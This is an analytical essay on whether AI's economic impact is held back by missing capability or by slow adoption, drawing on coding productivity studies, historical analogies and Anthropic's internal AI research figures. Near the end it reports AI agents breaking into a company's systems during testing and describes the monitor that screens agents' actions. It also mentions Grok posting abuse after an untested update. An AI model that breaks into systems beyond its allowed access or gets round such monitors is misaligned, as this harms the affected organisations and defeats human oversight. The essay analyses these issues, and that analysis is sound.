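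Test scores can also mislead when a test has poor *construct validity*, meaning that it doesn't measure well what it claims to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in a passage that Second Thoughts quotes, that the bar exam rewards recall of memorised material, which is what language models do best. A person who can recall the law has usually also learned other things a lawyer needs, so the exam works better for people than for AI. Anyone who uses such scores to estimate the first factor in the formula will overestimate it and then blame slow adoption for the difference.

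Patel says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It has not, so he concludes that the abilities he used to look for were not enough. He gives another explanation in the written text of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which is that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. AI that matches the median worker may therefore be worth less than it seems.

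Changing a definition after a failed prediction can be reasonable. But if people treat every shortfall in revenue as proof of a missing capability, no evidence could show that slow adoption was the obstacle. Griliches had the same problem when he predicted that a closer look would always show farmers had been right to wait.

### Writing software

Software development is the best field for testing whether AI lacks capability, because the other barriers to adoption are unusually low. Programmers like new tools, regulation is light, and much of the work is text.

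In the interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. He called this "a very weak criterion", since doing 90% of a software engineer's whole job would be far harder. He guessed that coding models were speeding up the overall work by 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million changes by about 160,000 developers. Their paper, *Who is using AI to code?*, estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. The two figures count different things at different dates, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many programmers were using AI much less than they could have.

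*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business software company that removed most of the barriers to adoption. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on users or usage, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double their output within a year. He measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are changes to shared code that have been accepted, normally after review by colleagues. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

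The company did not reach its target until the tenth month, when the average active developer made 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change in the same month among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, though these methods may understate a gain that grows over time.

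Output hardly changed when the officer announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. This gradual rise looks like people learning to use a tool, which would support Narayanan, but the tool was also improving, because Anthropic released three new models during those months. To separate the effects of capability and adoption, the researchers estimated the jump in output after each release and, as a check, after an imaginary release in August 2025. The imaginary release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that their method could not isolate the effect of better models, even with detailed records from inside one company.

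Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. The developers worked for the same company and had the same tools, so access cannot explain the difference. Perhaps AI is worse at understanding old code, or perhaps the company had not yet documented and reorganised that code for AI to use. The newer repositories also used more modern technology. The first explanation fits an earlier randomised trial, in which experienced programmers working on mature open-source projects took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025.

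Most of this evidence counts pull requests, which are also an imperfect measure of useful work, because the company's developers could have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. He and colleagues found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61, but they warn that their checks do not measure the value of the added code. They also regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was so favourable to AI.

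### From code to finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced what happened to the extra code. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows how much each kind of output grew among adopters of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

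| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

AI made these developers 17 times as productive or 30% more productive, depending on the row of the table. All of them had adopted AI, so low adoption cannot explain why the gain shrinks. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases.

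They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If code and human effort matter equally to begin with, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

Output = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

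where C is the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. Tripling the code raises output by only 24%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by 26%. If human effort also doubled, output would rise to 2.3 times its original level. A company in this position gains almost nothing from an even better code-writing model, but a great deal from a faster way to review.

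He and colleagues saw this bottleneck at their company, where the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Programmers elsewhere also report more reviewing. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

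The simple formula at the start therefore leaves out the next stage of work, where the benefit can still be lost even if AI is capable of a task and people have adopted it for that task. Whether this counts as missing capability depends on why people still work at that stage. They may review code because AI cannot judge whether it is good, which better AI would fix, or partly out of habit, which companies would have to change. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise as AI took over reviewing. This suggests that human review was partly habit, though serious faults can take years to appear.

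Some of the benefit may also disappear after release. Patel asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was. Demirer and colleagues looked for it in four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen sharply in two, more mildly in a third and little in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months after launch had not risen in any of them. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

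### Agents in large companies

AI is harder to introduce at most companies than at a software firm with enthusiastic management. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of businesses by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*, the same survey shows that the financial effect on whole companies still lags behind adoption.

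Companies have adopted AI faster than they have profited from it, but the productivity J-curve predicts such a lag even for a very capable technology. The lag therefore supports Patel less than it first seems to. The survey's overall results would also be slow to show any gain from agents in large companies, because only 36% of the 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. A rise of 13 points among them amounts to less than 5 points of the whole sample.

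Bureaucracy alone does not easily explain the gap between large and small organisations. Amodei says that start-ups adopt AI faster because they need fewer approvals, but in McKinsey's survey large organisations are ahead. Most small organisations are not technology start-ups, and they may have nobody who can connect an agent to their systems. If so, the barrier is a lack of expertise rather than bureaucracy, and Alexander's AGI that installs itself would remove that barrier.

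Differences between departments are no easier to interpret. IDM reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Manufacturing may be low because AI agents cannot handle machinery, or because a mistake on a production line costs more than one elsewhere. Software engineering may be lower than expected only because many of the organisations write no software.

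### Telling the two apart

Better evidence would come from changing one factor while holding the other fixed.

| What happens | Result if capability is missing | Result if adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| An eager user with no approvals to obtain tries AI on a task | They go on hiring people for it | They hand it over within months |
| A company keeps the same model for a year | The gains soon level off | The gains keep growing |
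| A company installs a better model and changes nothing else | The gains jump | The gains hardly change |
| A company reorganises its work around the same model | Little changes | The gains jump |

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments at three firms that gave a random subset of their developers an early autocomplete tool. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed about 26% more tasks, though the margin of error is wide. Everyone with access had the same tool, so different versions cannot explain why some used it and others did not. It may still have been more useful to less experienced developers, who were more likely to adopt it and also gained more from it.

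These trials randomised access to AI, but not the quality of the model or the way people worked. A company could randomise both. Suppose AI could do 40% of its teams' work and they use it for 10% of that, so AI does 4% of their work. The company gives some teams a better model that could do 60%, and AI's share rises to 6%. It gives others the old model and help reorganising their work, which doubles their adoption, and AI's share rises to 8%. Teams that get both reach 12%. The company would then know that the better model multiplied AI's share by 1.5 and the help multiplied it by 2. It could not have learned this from the average across teams if both had changed together.

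Without such an experiment, the most successful users are better evidence of capability than the average ones. If a new accounting firm built around AI did its clients' books with a tenth of the usual staff and no more errors than usual, that would show AI can do the work, even if few other firms had copied it. If many such firms tried and failed, that would be good evidence that AI cannot do the work yet, because new firms have no old procedures to defend.

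## Can a technology change the world while few people use it?

Adoption figures count every user equally. That was only slightly misleading for hybrid corn, since each farmer's choice of seed mostly affected his own harvest. It is more misleading when a few users can affect millions of people who never use the technology.

### Nuclear weapons and synthetic ammonia

Only nine of the world's nearly 200 states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945, when the two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan killed more than 100,000 people. The weapons have still influenced governments since then, because a state without them has to consider them before it attacks a state that has them. A survey of adoption would count most of the countries these weapons affect as non-users.

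Scholars disagree about how much nuclear weapons changed the world. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers would have avoided another world war anyway, because they remembered the last one and were mostly content with the status quo. If he is right, the weapons have done less to keep the peace than most people think. They would still have enormous potential significance, because a full-scale nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Knowing that nine states have nuclear weapons doesn't help us judge either their past effect or their potential effect.

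Similarly, few people make synthetic ammonia, but many depend on it. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen from the air, and the chemical company BASF opened the first factory to use the process in 1913. A few hundred plants now supply the world with ammonia, the raw material for nitrogen fertiliser. *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated that this fertiliser fed 48% of humanity. Vaclav Smil had earlier put the share at about 40% in *Enriching the Earth* (2001).

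Erisman and colleagues calculated that a hectare of farmland supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. If fertiliser had caused the whole increase, it would have fed 56% of people (2.4 out of 4.3), so by their estimate it caused most of the increase. The estimate doesn't measure how many would starve without fertiliser, because people could farm more land, spread more manure, grow more beans and eat less meat. Fogel's objection to the historians of railways applies here, but none of these alternatives is nearly as convenient a substitute as canals were for railways.

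Few factories make ammonia, but hundreds of millions of farmers use the fertiliser made from it. Its effect on food supplies came mostly after the Second World War, as farmers adopted it along with crop varieties that could make use of it. Its military effect came sooner and needed almost no diffusion, because it worked through one government. Within about two years of the first plant's opening, a handful of factories were keeping Germany supplied with explosives after the British blockade cut off its Chilean nitrate in the First World War.

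### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries have overtaken their rivals in power mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries, and that it mattered less who invented them or who dominated the newest industry. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, traces Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on diffusion to this book.

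One of Ding's cases is the contest between Germany, Britain and the United States from about 1870 to 1914. Germany had the best chemists. Its companies made well over four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and synthetic ammonia was developed there. Yet the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that workers could assemble a product from interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used the technique first for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. By Ding's figures, American manufacturing used machinery more than twice as intensively as British or German manufacturing in 1907. He attributes this to colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and to common standards that let one workshop use another's methods.

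The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of raw materials, which would have encouraged mass production whatever its colleges taught. Ding studies three industrial revolutions, too few to rule out such explanations. But the case does show that a country can lead the world in a spectacular new science and still gain less than a rival that uses a duller technology widely.

Ding's thesis is about economic growth over decades, so nuclear weapons do not refute it. Machine tools bring their benefits through use in thousands of workshops, whereas a nuclear weapon can matter if just one government is willing to threaten others with it. The argument over AI is partly about whether it will be more like machine tools or nuclear weapons. dkalish finds Ding convincing but suspects that focusing on the domestic economy means overlooking parts of international competition, including espionage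 against AI companies.

### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor drew their evidence from the most cautious users of AI, such as courts and hospitals, and that the most aggressive users will set the pace. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025 Grok's developer released an untested update, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

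Individuals can also bypass the institutions that would have slowed them down. A hospital that bought a tool for predicting sepsis in the 2010s needed a decision by its medical director, a contract worth millions of dollars, technicians to connect the tool and training for the staff. A doctor who wants feedback on a treatment plan can simply ask a chatbot. One member of the AI Futures Project, himself a doctor, reports that he and a growing number of colleagues do this regularly. The group thinks people start using AI at work so easily because they can consult it as they would a junior colleague.

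The boldest users of a technology set the pace for everyone only if they can put pressure on the rest. A law firm that uses AI to halve its fees may take clients from its competitors until they follow. But a hospital that adopts a risky tool endangers its own patients, and other hospitals can wait to see the results. The AI Futures Project says that some government archives still resist computers, but that this matters less than the fact that someone far above the archivists won office by being good at Twitter. That argument is reasonable for elections, where the winner governs everyone, but it does not apply to every field.

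The group's doubts about hours of use as a measure apply to government too. In April 2025, several news outlets suggested that the Trump administration had taken its tariff formula from a chatbot, because four popular models produced something similar when prompted. The government denied it. If an official did get the formula that way, a few minutes of use affected trade with most of the world and would not have shown up in any survey of working hours. Even then, AI's contribution would be the difference between that formula and the one the official would otherwise have used, which might have been just as crude.

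Three groups matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario: AI laboratories, the government and the military. The project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. For the military, it cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. The contracts are weak evidence, because they came to less than a thousandth of the department's annual budget and the project admits it does not know all the details of how the military uses AI.

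Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a count of users is little evidence of what they use AI for. Even in dangerous fields, they argue, most tasks are mundane, like the transcription that the survey of doctors counted as AI use. They consider it sensible for a doctor to ask AI for a second opinion, because an unreliable tool can still catch errors. The doctor still makes the decision, and malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage handing it over to AI. The objection applies equally to the 51% of government employees, since a clerk who uses AI to tidy up emails counts the same as an adviser who uses it to draft a regulation.

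A better measure would be how often AI changes a decision. Suppose 100,000 doctors each spend one minute a week asking a chatbot about a treatment plan, and change 2% of the plans as a result. Then 2,000 patients a week get different treatment. Whether this is good depends on how many of the changes are improvements. The AI Futures Project is right that so little use could matter a great deal, but its surveys do not show that it does.

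Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that bottlenecks outside the AI remain. They say they repeatedly find that AI speeds up the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while the slow parts stay slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. This argument is strong for the military, where an excellent plan still needs ships and crews, and for governments, which have to win votes and court cases. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones with fewer of these obstacles. That could happen, but it would take a political decision that better AI does not guarantee.

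This reply is weakest for AI laboratories, which face few such obstacles. But they employ so few people that the national figures would hardly change even if every employee used AI all day.

### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how a laboratory uses its own AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest of six levels on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work, but it is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.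 In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

A share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. The standard way to relate them is Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the work Claude leads had taken 26% of the time and now took none, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the other 74% would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. It could, since Claude helps with most of that work, but we can't tell from the 26% whether it does.

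Anthropic has run into this law. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that its engineers ship roughly eight times as much code as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code is now the constraint. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among ordinary developers, whose output of code grew far more than their output of finished software. Bottlenecks therefore persist inside laboratories, although a company can reorganise its code review much faster than a country can reorganise its courts.

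Evidence about the pace of research as a whole is harder to interpret. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. In November, the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI models, published an outside assessment based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the company had made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

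The two findings do not necessarily conflict. METR estimated the total acceleration and thought that AI was responsible for much of it. If AI made research 1.6 times as fast and other changes made it another 1.25 times as fast, the pace would double, but not because of AI alone. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. It was less sure whether the acceleration was limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and whether Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger.

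Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted details of what was driving the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the details would give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Chan, Padarath and colleagues had warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that existing data, mostly benchmarks, might not reflect how far companies had automated their research. They proposed tracking other measures, such as the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes on capital, which would show whether machines were displacing researchers.

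### The strength of the feedback loop

If AI speeds up AI research, better AI leads to faster research, which leads to better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop could keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is

a × b × c > 1

The first term, a, is the percentage by which the efficiency of AI algorithms grows for each 1% growth in research effort. They estimate it at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The last term, c, is how much a model's capability rises as algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and put c at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term, b, is the proportional increase in research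 effort from one more point on the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if b is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

There is almost no direct evidence about b, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. That is below the threshold, although Cunningham and colleagues think b has been rising.

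A loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress. With b at 9%, the product of the three terms is a little under 0.6. If the terms stayed constant, people's 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further improvement of nearly 6%, then another of about 3%, and so on. The total would eventually reach about 23%, more than double the original improvement. An acceleration like the one METR found therefore does not prove that AI progress has become self-sustaining.

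The 9% could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work, which is one input to research. If salaries are a third of the cost and computing power is most of the rest, a fourfold gain in people's work raises research effort by only about 3% a point. On the other hand, the 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If AI had made research only 1.5 times as productive after the first 11 points, reaching the fourfold gain would have taken about 20% from each of the last five, which is above the threshold.

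Other evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that such internal company evidence is necessary because public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up its own development.

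The loop could also run into limits. If training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI might improve quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at managing a hospital ward. METR raises a similar doubt when it questions whether its finding extends beyond well-specified tasks.

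AI laboratories need ever more money for computing power, and their revenue grows slowly if customers adopt AI slowly. Even small obstacles to deployment could therefore hold back research. At present, the laboratories get more of their budgets from investors than from revenue, so research can advance well ahead of adoption for as long as investors remain confident. The AI Futures Project's scenario needs few people to use AI for research, but it may need many people to buy AI, or at least many investors who expect them to.

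### Does testing count as deployment?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's computer systems during testing. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 restatement of their premise, which says that risks arise at deployment. Their original premise was that risks arise "primarily" at deployment, and the breach doesn't refute that, because one incident cannot show where most of the harm will come from.

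Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test becomes a deployment once the agents can reach outside systems, which is a reasonable use of "deployment". Somebody chose what the agents could reach, and stricter controls might have stopped the agents. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends largely on safeguards outside the model.

But the wider definition weakens their reassurance that a long chain between capabilities and effects gives people many chances to intervene. A product has to get past customers, professional bodies, insurers and courts, but an agent in a test, or one doing research for the company that built it, may face none of them. The chain can then be very short, and the company controls nearly all of it.

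Anthropic's figures give some idea of what that control involves. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. According to Mint, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to more than 20,000. A second system reviews the agents' records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. These numbers do not show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones the monitor missed.

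No survey of firms or workers would include those agents, so governments that rely on adoption figures would not know about them. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic flags AI systems' 'self-improvement'*, Anthropic argued that the public should know as much as possible of what the laboratories know about the pace of development. Ghaffary reports that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. Both disclosure and outside access are voluntary, so a laboratory could still keep its internal use of AI secret.
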